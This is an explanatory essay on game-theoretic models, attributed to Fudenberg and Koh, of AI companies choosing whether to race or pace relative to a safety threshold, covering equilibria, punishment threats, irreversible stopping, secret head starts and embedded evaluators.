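Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the frontier is 0.3 above the threshold. Racing forever is worth 0.220 times the leader's current profit, whatever its lead. If the firms are tied, pausing is worth 0.247. With a lead of 0.1, pausing at once is worth 0.227 to the leader, still slightly more than racing. With a lead of 0.2, it is worth 0.215, so the leader does better to race forever.

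Even a firm with no lead to lose keeps racing beyond the cutoff distance of 0.65 given in section 2, where the danger is greatest and the incentive to stop is weakest.

A leader above the threshold may also race for a while and pause later. Fudenberg and Koh show this in an example with a safety speed of 0.9 and a hazard that rises by 4.8 per unit of distance. These values give an effective hazard of 0.202, just above the upper cutoff of 0.2. From some starting points, the leader first moves further above the threshold, although it already intends to wait for its rival. It then pauses, and its lead shrinks faster than its distance from the threshold. The rival catches up before the threshold does. Both firms then pause until the threshold reaches them, and pace each other from then on.

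This path depends on the hazard rising with distance above the threshold. Close to the threshold the hazard is small, so the leader can gain extra growth at little risk before waiting becomes the better choice. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the leader gains nothing from such a delay and either accommodates immediately or races forever. The example also shows that firms above the upper cutoff do not always take the safest available path, even when they follow the pacing profile.

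### What makes pacing easier

The theorem is simpler to use if we divide the effective hazard by 1 − g. The pacing profile is an equilibrium if this ratio is at least α − β, and the racing profile is an equilibrium if it is at most α. In the base example the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the two limits are 1 and 2, so both profiles are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 1 covers three changes that raise this ratio or leave it the same: a higher hazard, more patient firms and a faster safety threshold.

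A higher hazard at any distance makes racing less valuable but doesn't change the value of pacing along the threshold. If the hazard rises linearly with distance and the other values stay as in the base example, pacing is an equilibrium when the slope is at least about 2.9, and racing is an equilibrium until the slope reaches about 7.5. The base example's slope of 6.4 is towards the upper end of the range where both are equilibria.

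Making a technology less dangerous can therefore make a disaster more likely. Suppose the firms are pacing at a slope of 6.4 and someone finds a way to cut the hazard by two thirds at every distance above the threshold. Permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium, because both firms now prefer to race. If they race, the chance of disaster within two units of time rises from zero to almost 90 per cent. This doesn't happen if safety work raises the threshold itself, since firms can then advance further without danger.

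The discount rate does not appear in the cutoffs, so patience affects which profiles are equilibria only by changing the effective hazard. If the discount rate in the base example fell from 3 to 2, the effective hazard would rise from 0.90 to 1.12, and the racing profile would no longer be an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience does not affect which profiles are equilibria.

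A faster safety threshold favours pacing, or at worst changes nothing. A racing firm pulls away from a faster threshold more slowly, so the race becomes less dangerous, but a pacing firm can also grow faster, so racing offers less extra growth. The loss of extra growth matters at least as much as the reduction in danger, because each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the step before. In the base example, the racing profile stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds about 0.66.

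With a constant hazard, racing stops being an equilibrium as g approaches 1, because a firm doing safety work then almost keeps up with one at full speed. The effective hazard stays fixed while both cutoffs shrink towards zero. For example, if the effective hazard is 0.9 and α is 2, the racing profile fails as soon as g exceeds 0.55.

If the hazard rises linearly from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is close to 1. After racing for a time t, the firms are only (1 − g)t above the threshold, so the hazard shrinks towards zero as g approaches 1. The extra growth from racing shrinks at the same rate, so g being close to 1 does not by itself determine whether firms race. The ratio of effective hazard to 1 − g approaches the slope of the hazard divided by r − α + β, which is half the slope in the base example.

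If the slope is 3, the ratio is about 1.03 at a g of 0.5 and rises towards 1.5 as g approaches 1. It stays between the limits of 1 and 2 over this range, so racing and pacing are both equilibria however close safety work comes to matching the speed of development. Racing remains an equilibrium as g approaches 1 whenever the slope is no more than 4. At the base example's slope of 6.4, the ratio approaches 3.2, so racing stops being an equilibrium if the threshold moves fast enough.

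Stronger competition between the firms makes pacing easier, which may be surprising. A larger β means that a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits, and it lowers the lower cutoff. When both firms advance together, the rival's progress cancels part of each firm's gain from its own, and it cancels more when β is larger. The firms then give up less by slowing down together.

Raising β from 1 to 1.5 in the base example halves the lower cutoff, from 0.5 to 0.25. The effective hazard falls by much less, from 0.90 to 0.81. It falls because profits in a joint race now grow more slowly, so the late, dangerous part of the race counts for less. For the less dangerous technology, with a slope of 2.2, the change makes pacing possible. Its effective hazard was 0.40, below the old cutoff of 0.5, and is now 0.35, above the new cutoff of 0.25.

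The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, does not contain β, so both firms racing remains an equilibrium in both examples when rivalry is stronger. However, two firms that raced because both gained from it may, under stronger rivalry, race only because neither trusts the other to pace.

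## Can the threat of a future race keep firms at a safe pace?

Under the pacing profile of section 3, if two firms break away from the safety threshold together and later return to a safety tie, they pace as if they had never broken away. In other subgame-perfect equilibria, they can punish each other for the earlier breach.

The simplest plan of this kind is the one from section 1, in which both firms pace until one departs and then race forever. This is a grim trigger, which economists developed for repeated games, where the same players face the same choices again and again. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) explains that, under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above a certain minimum, and that a grim trigger is a standard way to do it. But a capability race isn't a repeated game, because what a firm builds today permanently changes its profits and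 the danger. Fudenberg and Koh therefore have to work out separately what a threat can achieve.

### Pace until someone departs, then race forever

Proposition 3 gives the conditions under which this grim trigger works when even the smallest departure starts the race. The hazard must never exceed (1 − g)α, which equals 1 with the base example's values. The base example fails this condition because its hazard rises without limit, but the constant hazard of 0.6 from section 3 meets it.

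Under that ceiling, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if each firm values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing at every safety tie. If a firm values joint racing more at even one later tie, it will do better by racing when it gets there, whatever its rival does. If neither firm does at any tie, the grim trigger is enough to keep both pacing.

The firms would carry out the threat if pacing during a race would lower their expected profit. Suppose the hazard is 0.6, the race has started and a firm considers pacing for 0.2 units of time while its rival races on. At best, the firm is far enough ahead to keep the frontier at the threshold by itself, so it avoids an accumulated hazard of 0.12 and is about 13 per cent more likely to survive. But it ends up with 0.1 less capability than if it had raced, which lowers its profit by 18 per cent at every later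 date. Its expected profit is then about 8 per cent lower, so it keeps racing. The gain and the loss would cancel out at a hazard of 1, which sets the ceiling.

Joint racing is also the harshest punishment available. A firm can always race, so no equilibrium can give it less than the payoff that racing guarantees, and joint racing gives it exactly that payoff. So if the grim trigger cannot sustain permanent pacing, no other threat can.

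With the exponential profits used so far, the comparison is the same at every tie, and pacing is possible from the same lower cutoff as in the Markov equilibria. So conditioning on past play doesn't let firms pace permanently at any lower hazard. Proposition 3 also covers any smooth profit functions, even different ones for the two firms, as long as each firm's profit rises at a proportional rate of at least α with its own capability and never rises with its rival's.

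With such functions, the comparison can change as the firms advance. Suppose β is 1 today but falls permanently to 0.7 beyond some capability level, perhaps because the firms come to serve different markets. With a hazard of 0.6, beyond that level racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.426. Permanent pacing is therefore impossible from the start, however far away that level is.

### When no threat is enough

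Section 3 showed that firms won't pace forever if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). They might still pace for a few years, pause now and then, or let one firm go ahead for a while. Theorem 2(a) rules out all of these if the firms also discount the future strongly enough:

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

Under the theorem's conditions, two firms that start from a safety tie both race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each firm can guarantee itself R(0), so their combined equilibrium payoff must be at least 2R(0). No path gives them more than that, and only joint racing gives them as much.

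Discounting matters because an unequal race can eventually produce more total profit than an equal one. With α at 2 and β at 1, if one firm races while the other pauses, their combined profit is lower than in a joint race for the first 0.48 units of time and higher afterwards. After one unit it is 7.8, compared with 5.4 in a joint race. The frontier, and so the danger, is the same in both cases. Patient firms might therefore find an arrangement that is more profitable for both than joint racing, but impatient firms care too little about the later gain.

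For these values of α and β, the right-hand side is 5. The condition fails at the base example's discount rate of 3, because the effective hazard must also be below 0.5. It holds at a discount rate of 5 and an effective hazard of 0.3, where racing is worth 0.233 and pacing 0.222. Such a firm would be very impatient, discounting future profits at about 50 per cent a year if profits in a joint race grew by 10 per cent a year.

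Weaker rivalry makes the condition easier to meet. If β were 0.2 instead of 1, the right-hand side would fall to about 2.2, and a discount rate of 3 would meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so firms too patient to meet it may also have no alternative to racing.

### What a firm can guarantee itself by pausing

For more dangerous technologies, Fudenberg and Koh look for a limit on the probability of disaster in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. They begin with the lowest payoff a firm could be forced to accept. If that payoff is high enough, disaster can't be too likely too early, because the firms would not earn enough before it to reach that payoff.

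At a safety tie, a firm can get R(0) by racing, but it may be able to guarantee itself more by pausing briefly. Suppose g is 0.6 and firm A pauses for 0.1 units of time while firm B races, which puts B 0.04 above the threshold. B could then wait 0.067 units for the threshold to catch up, and pace after that. Even if A races as soon as its pause ends, it needs 0.15 units to reach the threshold, so B can pace safely for a while before the firms are level. Once they are level, B can again guarantee itself R(0).

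The plan B chooses must be worth at least as much to it as this cautious option. B earns nothing after a disaster, so a plan that is valuable to B must avoid disaster for some time, which also benefits A. A's profits may still shrink while B's grow, but only at limited rates. Fudenberg and Koh use those limits to derive a minimum payoff for A from B's minimum payoff.

If A's new minimum is higher than R(0), the same argument applies again. B's cautious option ends at a safety tie, where B can now also count on the higher minimum. This makes the option worth more, which raises A's minimum again. The successive minimums converge to a limit, V∞. With the base example's values of r, α and β, each round closes at least three quarters of the remaining gap to V∞.

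The argument requires r to be greater than α and g to be greater than one half. The first condition keeps the comparison of the firms' payoffs meaningful even if B's profits grow as fast as possible. The second ensures that the threshold reaches B before A can, which gives B its period of safe pacing. The base example doesn't meet the second condition, because its g is exactly one half.

Fudenberg and Koh turn the guarantee into a limit on risk by calculating the most that two firms could earn on average if the accumulated hazard reached z by date t. They assume the danger comes as late as possible before t and that there is none afterwards. The ceiling on accumulated hazard, Λ̄(t), is the largest z that still leaves the firms an average of V∞, so the probability of disaster by date t is at most 1 − e^(−Λ̄(t)).

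This ceiling is often no help. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, pausing cannot raise the guarantee above R(0) unless the effective hazard exceeds 2, which is more than twice the upper cutoff for any g above one half. When the effective hazard is 2 or less, the ceiling equals the probability of disaster in an unrestrained race.

The guarantee improves at extreme hazards. With g at 0.9 and a constant hazard of 20, a hundred times the upper cutoff, racing is worth 0.045 and the guarantee is about 0.049. So no subgame-perfect equilibrium can have both firms racing forever from a safety tie. This is stronger than Theorem 1, which ruled out only the profile in which both firms race from every state. However, the upper bound on the probability of disaster after a quarter of a unit of time is still above 99 per cent, almost the same as in a full race. In this example, firms must slow down at some point,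 but the argument barely limits the probability of disaster.

### Taking turns

The threat of a race can also support arrangements that are worse for everyone except the firms. In Proposition 2, the hazard is constant above the threshold and lies between the two cutoffs, and r plus the hazard is less than α. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can then earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One firm races while the other pauses, then they swap roles, and any departure from the schedule starts a permanent race.

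A firm gives up profit while its rival develops, but gains more during its own turn. Its profit then grows faster than discounting and the hazard reduce its value, because α is greater than r plus the hazard. Each turn must be longer than the last because the firm has further to catch up.

Suppose r is 1.2, the hazard is 0.6, and α, β and g are as in the base example. Pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm, while taking turns can be worth more than 5. But taking turns is no safer than joint racing. Exactly one firm develops at any time, so the firms' average capability rises at 0.5, the same speed as the threshold. The frontier is above that average except when the firms are level. The firms therefore face the hazard of 0.6 almost all the time, with a 45 per cent chance of disaster in the first unit of time.

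The size of the gain shouldn't be taken too seriously. Under the same conditions, a firm whose rival paused forever could race alone and have an infinite expected value, despite the danger. The result depends on exponential profits that never level off, and it requires much more patience than the base example, where r alone is greater than α. Still, the result shows that firms can cooperate, and profit from it, without making anyone safer.

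### Would the firms carry out the threat?

A threat to race may not be credible if both firms would gain by dropping it together, even when neither would gain by dropping it alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that after a breach the players could agree to overlook it and go back to cooperating. If they expect to do this, the threat no longer deters a breach. *Subgame Credible Nash Equilibrium* (2022) notes that a player using a grim trigger punishes itself forever in order to punish its opponent.

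With the same constant hazard of 0.6, suppose two tied firms have raced for 0.02 units of time beyond the threshold. Racing forever, as the grim trigger requires, is worth 0.385 to each. Pausing until the threshold catches up and then pacing is worth 0.392, so both would prefer a truce. After about 0.037 units of racing, the wait would be long enough that both firms prefer to race on, and they no longer have a reason to renegotiate. The objection therefore applies to short breaches, which are the ones a firm would expect its rival to forgive.

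Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never both prefer to switch from one of its continuations to another. Cooperation can meet this condition if the punishment benefits the injured player. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. After a breach, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 3 in that round instead of 2, so it has no reason to forgive the offender early. The offender accepts the punishment if a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third of the same payoff today, which is also the threshold for sustaining cooperation with a grim trigger.

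*Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) finds that almost every two-player repeated game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test if the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions and corrected it by making the conditions slightly stricter. These results are for repeated games, so they do not automatically apply to a race in which capability accumulates.

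Another possibility is to discourage firms from offering a truce. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) models players who make and reject proposals openly. A player who proposes to end a punishment can do worse if the other refuses, and the player who refuses gets more than the truce would have given it. The paper compares this to rewarding someone who exposes a bribe. For this to work between two AI firms, they would need a shared understanding of how to treat such offers, and the race would have to allow a suitable reward for refusing.

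The best reply is that the firms may not need the grim trigger. In the pacing profile from section 2, a rival matches a breach immediately and both firms then pause until the threshold reaches them, so the profile already includes forgiveness. A firm that races for 0.02 units before the pause gets a total value of 0.391, compared with 0.400 from pacing throughout, because it gains no lead and has to sit through a dangerous pause. Tied firms also have no reason to renegotiate for a different common speed, because the profile already sets the best common speed for both at every distance from the threshold.

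This reply works only if the rival sees the breach at once. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the pacing profile is an equilibrium for exponential profits only. For the more general profit functions in Proposition 3, they rely on the grim trigger, so the objection still partly applies. It also applies to taking turns, which in their proof depends on the threat of a permanent race that both firms would rather avoid.

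## How far does the race go if a firm that stops cannot restart?

A firm that can resume racing at any moment is not bound by a decision to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study the opposite case, in which stopping is final, because a company that gives up development also loses its teams, infrastructure and organisation, which may be too expensive to rebuild.

In the version of 17 August 2026, two firms start level and both advance at a speed of 1. Neither can go slower, so each decides only when to stop. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has built, but its rival's further progress reduces those earnings.

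The hazard depends on how advanced the frontier is and never falls as the frontier advances. This is transition risk, so the danger ends only when both firms have stopped. In this part of the paper, each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational. (Section 6 covers late detection and committed racers.)

### When a lone firm stops

Suppose one firm has stopped for good, while the other is still developing and earns a flow profit of π. If the active firm stops now, the danger ends and the present value of its future profits is π/r.

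It could instead continue for a short time dt and then stop. Let m be its proportional gain, the rate at which its own progress raises its profit, and λ the current hazard. During the delay it earns π × dt. The value of everything afterwards grows by a fraction m × dt because of the better technology, and shrinks by (r + λ) × dt because of discounting and the chance of disaster. The total change is

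π dt + (m − r − λ) dt × π/r = (m − λ) dt × π/r

The firm therefore continues as long as m is greater than λ. The discount rate cancels out because the profit earned during the delay exactly makes up for receiving the rest later. The single firm in section 1 faced the same comparison.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that m − λ falls as the firm moves ahead of a rival that has stopped, so the firm has a single best stopping point. They also assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress. A firm then has no stronger reason to continue when its rival is far behind than when the two are level.

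### The ceiling

The ceiling is the capability level at which a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped there. It is the first level at which the proportional gain of two tied firms no longer exceeds the hazard.

One of the paper's examples is a contest for market share. The total prize grows at a rate of 0.3 with a firm's own capability. (Fudenberg and Koh call this rate β, but it is not the β of section 2.) The parameter γ measures how strongly a lead raises a firm's share of the prize. With γ at 1, a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 per cent. A firm's proportional gain is then

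m = 0.3 + γ × (rival's share)

Tied firms have half the market each, so with γ at 1 the gain is 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at 0.4 per unit of capability. It quadruples to 0.8 at a capability level of (ln 4)/0.4, or about 3.47. If one unit took a year, the race would last about three and a half years, and the profits of two tied firms would grow by 35 per cent a year. These numbers are illustrations too.

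The frontier does not pass the ceiling in any equilibrium. The proof begins with a firm that reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped there or earlier. By the stopping rule, the firm stops at once.

Now suppose both firms are still active at the ceiling. If A stops, B sees this and becomes a lone firm at the ceiling, so it stops immediately too. The danger ends and A keeps half the market. If A carries on, its best outcome is that B stops and A goes ahead alone, but by the stopping rule even this is worth less to A than stopping. If B also carries on, A does worse still. A therefore stops, and so does B.

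The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops at the ceiling can count on the remaining firms to stop too. It also works if two active firms are more dangerous than one. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh show that the limit in that case depends on the hazard from a single active firm, because the last active firm faces only that hazard. If two active firms doubled the hazard in the example, the limit would still be 3.47, but if both firms went that far, the chance of disaster on the way would rise from 78 to 95 per cent.

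The 78 per cent figure applies to the original example, in which the accumulated hazard is 1.5 at the ceiling, the point where profit no longer justifies more risk. A disaster is likely before the firms reach that point.

### The floor

Firms also never stop below the level where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival has stayed at the starting level. In the example, a monopolist's gain at capability x is 0.3 + 1/(e^x + 1). The gain and the hazard are both 0.43 at a capability of about 1.91, so firms never stop below that level. The chance of disaster by that point is 44 per cent.

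The last active firm always has a rival at or above the starting level, so its proportional gain is at least as high as a monopolist's, and it won't stop before reaching the floor. The race could otherwise end below the floor only if both firms stopped at the same moment, but a firm that expected its rival to stop then would do better to continue alone for a while. Every equilibrium frontier in the example is therefore between 1.91 and 3.47.

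### Further than either firm wants

Both firms stop without an agreement or a regulator, but they stop much later than they would like.

If the two firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop at a level of about 1.01, where the chance of disaster would be 22 per cent. When both advance, neither gains market share, so each firm's profit grows only with the prize, at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard reaches 0.3 at that level. The agreed level is below the floor, so the firms go past it in every equilibrium.

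In units of the profit each firm earns at the start, a joint stop at 1.01 is worth 10.5 to each firm and a joint stop at the ceiling is worth 7.3. If neither had begun to develop, each would have had 10, so with these numbers a race to the ceiling leaves both firms poorer.

However, neither firm would gain by stopping alone at 1.01. Its rival would carry on to about 2.3, and the firm that stopped would get only 3.8, because it would lose market share and still face the danger.

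All three games from section 1 appear in this race. Up to 1.01, both firms gain from advancing together, as in Deadlock. Between 1.01 and 3.47 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 3.47 they would be in an assurance game. Two rational firms that see each other clearly will coordinate on stopping in the assurance game, so they never go beyond 3.47. Seeing each other doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that sees its rival stop gains by continuing.

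### What fiercer rivalry does

A higher γ makes market share more sensitive to a lead. The next table shows the effect of raising γ while the other numbers stay the same.

| γ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 94% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 5.49 | 98% |

If γ is zero, the firms split the market equally whatever they do, so they have no reason to go past the level they would choose together. As γ rises, the ceiling rises too, because a tied firm gains more by moving slightly ahead. The joint optimum stays at 1.01, since firms that advance together never gain share from each other, so any advance beyond that level comes from competition for market share.

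The floor first rises and then falls. It falls because a monopolist with a sharp advantage has almost no market share left to gain after a little progress.

Stronger rivalry made pacing easier in section 3, where it meant a higher β, which doesn't raise a firm's gain from its own progress. Here it means a higher γ, which does raise that gain when the two firms are level.

We can see the difference by using section 2's exponential profits in the irreversible model. A firm's proportional gain is then always α, wherever its rival is, so the floor and the ceiling coincide. With α at 2 and the same hazard as above, both firms stop at 5.76. Making rivalry fiercer by raising β from 1 to 1.5 doesn't change that level. It does make the race more wasteful for the firms, because the level at which they would jointly choose to stop falls from 4.02 to 2.29.

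A higher hazard lowers both the floor and the ceiling. A larger market also lowers both in another of the paper's examples, where progress reduces production costs and firms compete by choosing how much to sell. Firms in a larger market already have wider profit margins, so they gain proportionally less from a further cut in costs, and the stopping rule depends on proportional gains.

### Stopping together or apart

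When the ceiling is finite, an equilibrium race ends either with both firms stopping exactly at the ceiling or with them stopping at different levels, both below it.

The two firms cannot stop together below the ceiling, because either would rather continue alone for a while. Nor can one stop early while the other goes to the ceiling, because the firm that stopped early could have gone there too and had better technology without advancing the frontier, and therefore without increasing the danger.

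A firm that stops first falls behind, but it may also lead its rival to stop sooner. Once the rival is ahead, it has more than half the market and less left to win, so it stops before the ceiling. The first firm therefore weighs its lost market share against the shorter period of danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that an equilibrium in which both firms stop at the ceiling exists if and only if stopping first at an earlier level is never worth more than stopping together at the ceiling. If stopping first is always worth strictly less, both firms stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium.

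When γ is 1, stopping first is worth 2.1 at the starting level, 3.7 at level 1, 5.4 at level 2 and 6.8 at level 3. Reaching the ceiling is worth more, at 7.3, so both firms race to it.

With γ at 2, a leader's incentive to continue falls much faster. In one equilibrium, one firm stops at about 3.9 and the other at about 4.2, both below the ceiling of 4.68. The firm that stops first gets 4.9, slightly more than the 4.8 it would get if both stopped at the ceiling, and the other gets about 6.4. The chance of disaster is 88 per cent instead of 94. In the paper's plots, the two stopping levels clearly differ once γ is above about 1.8.

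So a race between two very fierce competitors can end a little below its ceiling, when one of them stops. The model doesn't determine which one, since the firms are identical, and each would prefer the other to stop first.

### If the danger remains after both firms stop

Stopping is attractive in this model because it makes the technology safe. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that instead stays forever at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. They call this accumulative risk, and it is a form of state risk.

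A lone firm that stops now has a future worth π/(r + λ) instead of π/r. If it continues for a short time first, it raises its profit but leaves itself with a slightly higher hazard for good. Let λ′ be the speed at which the hazard is rising. The firm then continues as long as

m > λ′/(r + λ)

The firm faces the present hazard whether or not it stops, so only a further increase gives it a reason to stop. If the hazard is flat, λ′ is zero and a lone firm never stops, however severe the danger. Suppose the hazard is a constant 5 per unit of time, so a disaster comes after 0.2 units on average. With transition risk, two firms with a proportional gain of 0.8 would stop immediately. If the hazard persists, stopping protects neither firm, so both continue in order to earn what profit they can before the disaster.

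Even a growing hazard may grow too slowly to put a ceiling on the race. In the market-share example with γ at 1, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4. The right-hand side of the rule is therefore 0.4 × λ/(0.1 + λ), which is always below 0.4. The proportional gain of tied firms is 0.8, so the race that had a ceiling of 3.47 no longer has a finite one. One firm might still stop if it fell behind or got ahead, but the result doesn't limit how far the two can go while tied.

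If the hazard grew at a rate of 1, the ceiling would be 0.69 if the danger persisted after the firms stopped, and 1.39 if it ended when they stopped. A persistent danger can shorten the race because each advance permanently adds to the risk. Whether it does depends on how fast the hazard is growing, which a firm cannot tell from the current level of danger alone.

The moving-threshold model also has state risk, but if firms pause, the threshold eventually catches up and they are safe. Firms can therefore have a reason to wait even when the hazard above the threshold is flat, whereas in the accumulative variant the frontier never becomes safe.

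### How the two models differ

Firms' ability to observe each other perfectly does more to limit the race when a firm that stops cannot restart. In Fudenberg and Koh's moving-threshold model, two firms between the cutoffs may race forever even though each sees everything the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm at the ceiling knows that if it stops, its rival will stop immediately and neither can restart.

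Stopping permanently also has a drawback, because the firm gives up all further progress, even if researchers later find a way to make it safe. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work and say it would raise a different problem, how to sustain restraint over time. The moving-threshold model takes up that problem but also changes the kind of risk, so one can't tell from comparing the two papers how much of the difference in their results comes from reversibility alone.

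| | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | *Racing to Ruin*, with perfect observation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Any speed from 0 to 1, at every moment | When to stop advancing at a speed of 1 |
| Reversibility | Firms can pause and resume | Stopping is final |
| Safety threshold | Known to both firms and rising at speed g | None; the firms do not know which level would be disastrous |
| Risk | Depends on the frontier's distance above the threshold and continues during a pause there | Depends on the frontier and ends once both firms have stopped |
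| What decides the outcome | Effective hazard against the extra profit growth from racing | Current hazard against the proportional gain from a firm's own progress |
| Patience | Favours pacing or makes no difference | Does not change the floor or the ceiling |
| Main result | At low hazard, firms at a safety tie cannot pace forever; at intermediate hazard, the racing and pacing profiles are both equilibria; at high hazard, only the pacing profile is | Every equilibrium frontier lies between the floor and the ceiling |

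## What if firms cannot see, or do not trust, each other?

In the models so far, each firm always knows how far its rival has got and is sure that the rival will slow down or stop if that is profitable. Fudenberg and Koh relax these assumptions in both papers. In the moving-threshold model, a firm can speed up in secret. In the irreversible model, a firm can stop without its rival noticing, or it may face a rival that will never stop.

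### A secret head start

In section 3, a firm that moved past the safety threshold gained no lead, because its rival matched its speed at once. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, so that each model reaches the market a fixed time L after the firm builds it. Until then, the model earns nothing and adds nothing to the danger, and the rival cannot see it.

A pacing firm now has to keep its internal models ahead of today's threshold by gL, the amount the threshold will rise before release, so that its products are exactly at the threshold when they come out.

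Suppose g is 0.5, the lag L is 0.2, and firm A starts racing at date 0 while firm B paces. B notices only at date 0.2, when A begins to release models more advanced than pacing would allow. B then starts racing too, but its products don't begin to improve faster until date 0.4. Between those two dates, A's products advance twice as fast as B's, which puts A 0.1 ahead. In general, the lead is L(1 − g). B can't close it because A is also at full speed, so with the base example's values A earns 35 per cent more than B until a disaster strikes.

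The cheat's payoff, which we can call C(L), has one part for the time when only its own products advance at full speed and another for the time when both firms' products do:

C(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp[−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)] ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫_L^∞ exp[−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)] ds

As in section 2, Λ(s) is the accumulated hazard of a race from the threshold. The factor in front of the second integral comes from the lasting lead. The calculation leaves out the first L units of time, when nothing the firms do can affect their profits.

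With a constant hazard of 0.6 and the base example's other values, this simplifies to

C(L) = 0.476 − 0.092 × e^(−2.1L)

With no lag, a firm that cheats gets 0.385, the value of joint racing, which is less than the 0.400 from joint pacing. As the lag grows, the cheating firm's payoff approaches 0.476, which is what a firm gets by racing alone in section 3's prisoner's dilemma. A longer lag therefore gradually restores the prisoner's dilemma that instant observation had removed.

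Cheating breaks even at a lag of about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh call this break-even lag L*, and the next table lists it for other constant hazards.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which firms can pace, L* | Cheat's lead at that lag | Cheat's profit as a multiple of its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
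| 1 or more | No limit | Any | Any |

If a unit of time lasted ten years, L* would be about ten and a half months at a hazard of 0.6 and six years at 0.9. These figures illustrate how steeply L* rises with the hazard and are not estimates of how much secrecy real companies could tolerate. Just above the lower cutoff, even a short lag makes pacing impossible, while close to the upper cutoff, firms can pace even though each could secretly build a large lead.

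### What a lag changes and what it leaves alone

Proposition 4 sets out when joint pacing or joint racing with a lag is a Nash equilibrium in which neither firm randomises.

| Hazard | Can the firms pace jointly? | Can they race jointly? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective hazard below (1 − g)(α − β) | No, at any lag | Yes, at every lag |
| Effective hazard at least (1 − g)(α − β), actual hazard always below (1 − g)α | Only if the lag is at most L* | Yes, at every lag |
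| Effective hazard at least (1 − g)α | Yes, at every lag | Yes, at every lag |

At low hazard, pacing fails even when rivals can respond at once, and a lag in their response makes racing ahead more tempting. The result is strong because it holds even if firms can make empty threats, which Nash equilibrium allows.

At intermediate hazard, the firms use a delayed version of section 4's grim trigger. Each firm paces as long as it has always paced and has seen nothing from its rival inconsistent with pacing. Otherwise it races forever. A firm that discovers a breach doesn't know what else its rival has built since, but Fudenberg and Koh show that racing is then at least as profitable as any slower plan, whatever the rival has hidden. The firms would therefore carry out the threat, although section 4's objection still applies, since both might prefer to overlook a small breach. The best answer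 to that objection, the forgiving pacing profile, relied on firms seeing a breach at once.

At high hazard, the firms can keep pacing without threatening or observing each other. Suppose the hazard is a constant 1.1 and B would never notice A racing, so B would keep pacing forever. A would still get only 0.385 from racing, compared with 0.400 from pacing. Each firm can therefore plan to pace whatever happens, and the length of the lag doesn't matter.

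The table does not cover technologies whose effective hazard lies between the two cutoffs but whose actual hazard rises above (1 − g)α far from the threshold. For these technologies, pacing is still impossible if C(L) exceeds the value of pacing, but Proposition 4 does not establish that a shorter lag is enough to make pacing possible. Proposition 4 also requires the hazard to have a ceiling, and the hazard in the base example has none.

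Joint racing remains an equilibrium outcome in every row because, when the firms are tied, one firm slowing down alone does not lower the frontier. Section 3 ruled out the racing profile above the upper cutoff by considering what a firm with a lead would do, but Nash equilibrium does not require a firm's choices to be optimal in situations that never arise, and neither firm gains a lead when both race from a tie. Shortening the lag can therefore make pacing possible, but two firms that expect each other to race may keep racing.

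### What an embedded evaluator would change

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators inside the companies. C(L) depends on how long the rival stays uninformed. If the hazard is 0.8 and a new model stays hidden for 0.5 units of time, a cheat gets 0.410 and pacing fails. If an evaluator tells the rival after 0.1 units, the cheat gets only 0.373 and both firms can pace, even though neither releases anything sooner.

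This works only if the evaluator's findings reach the other firm. An evaluator that reports only to the company it works in, or to a regulator who keeps the results confidential, does not speed up the rival's response. Both companies also need an evaluator. If only one has an evaluator, the other could still cheat profitably, and joint pacing requires both to resist the temptation to cheat.

Public statements don't shorten the lag either. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Each company could learn something from this about what the others want, but not what they are building. Promising to admit evaluators is a first step, but the lag won't shorten until the evaluators have access and start reporting.

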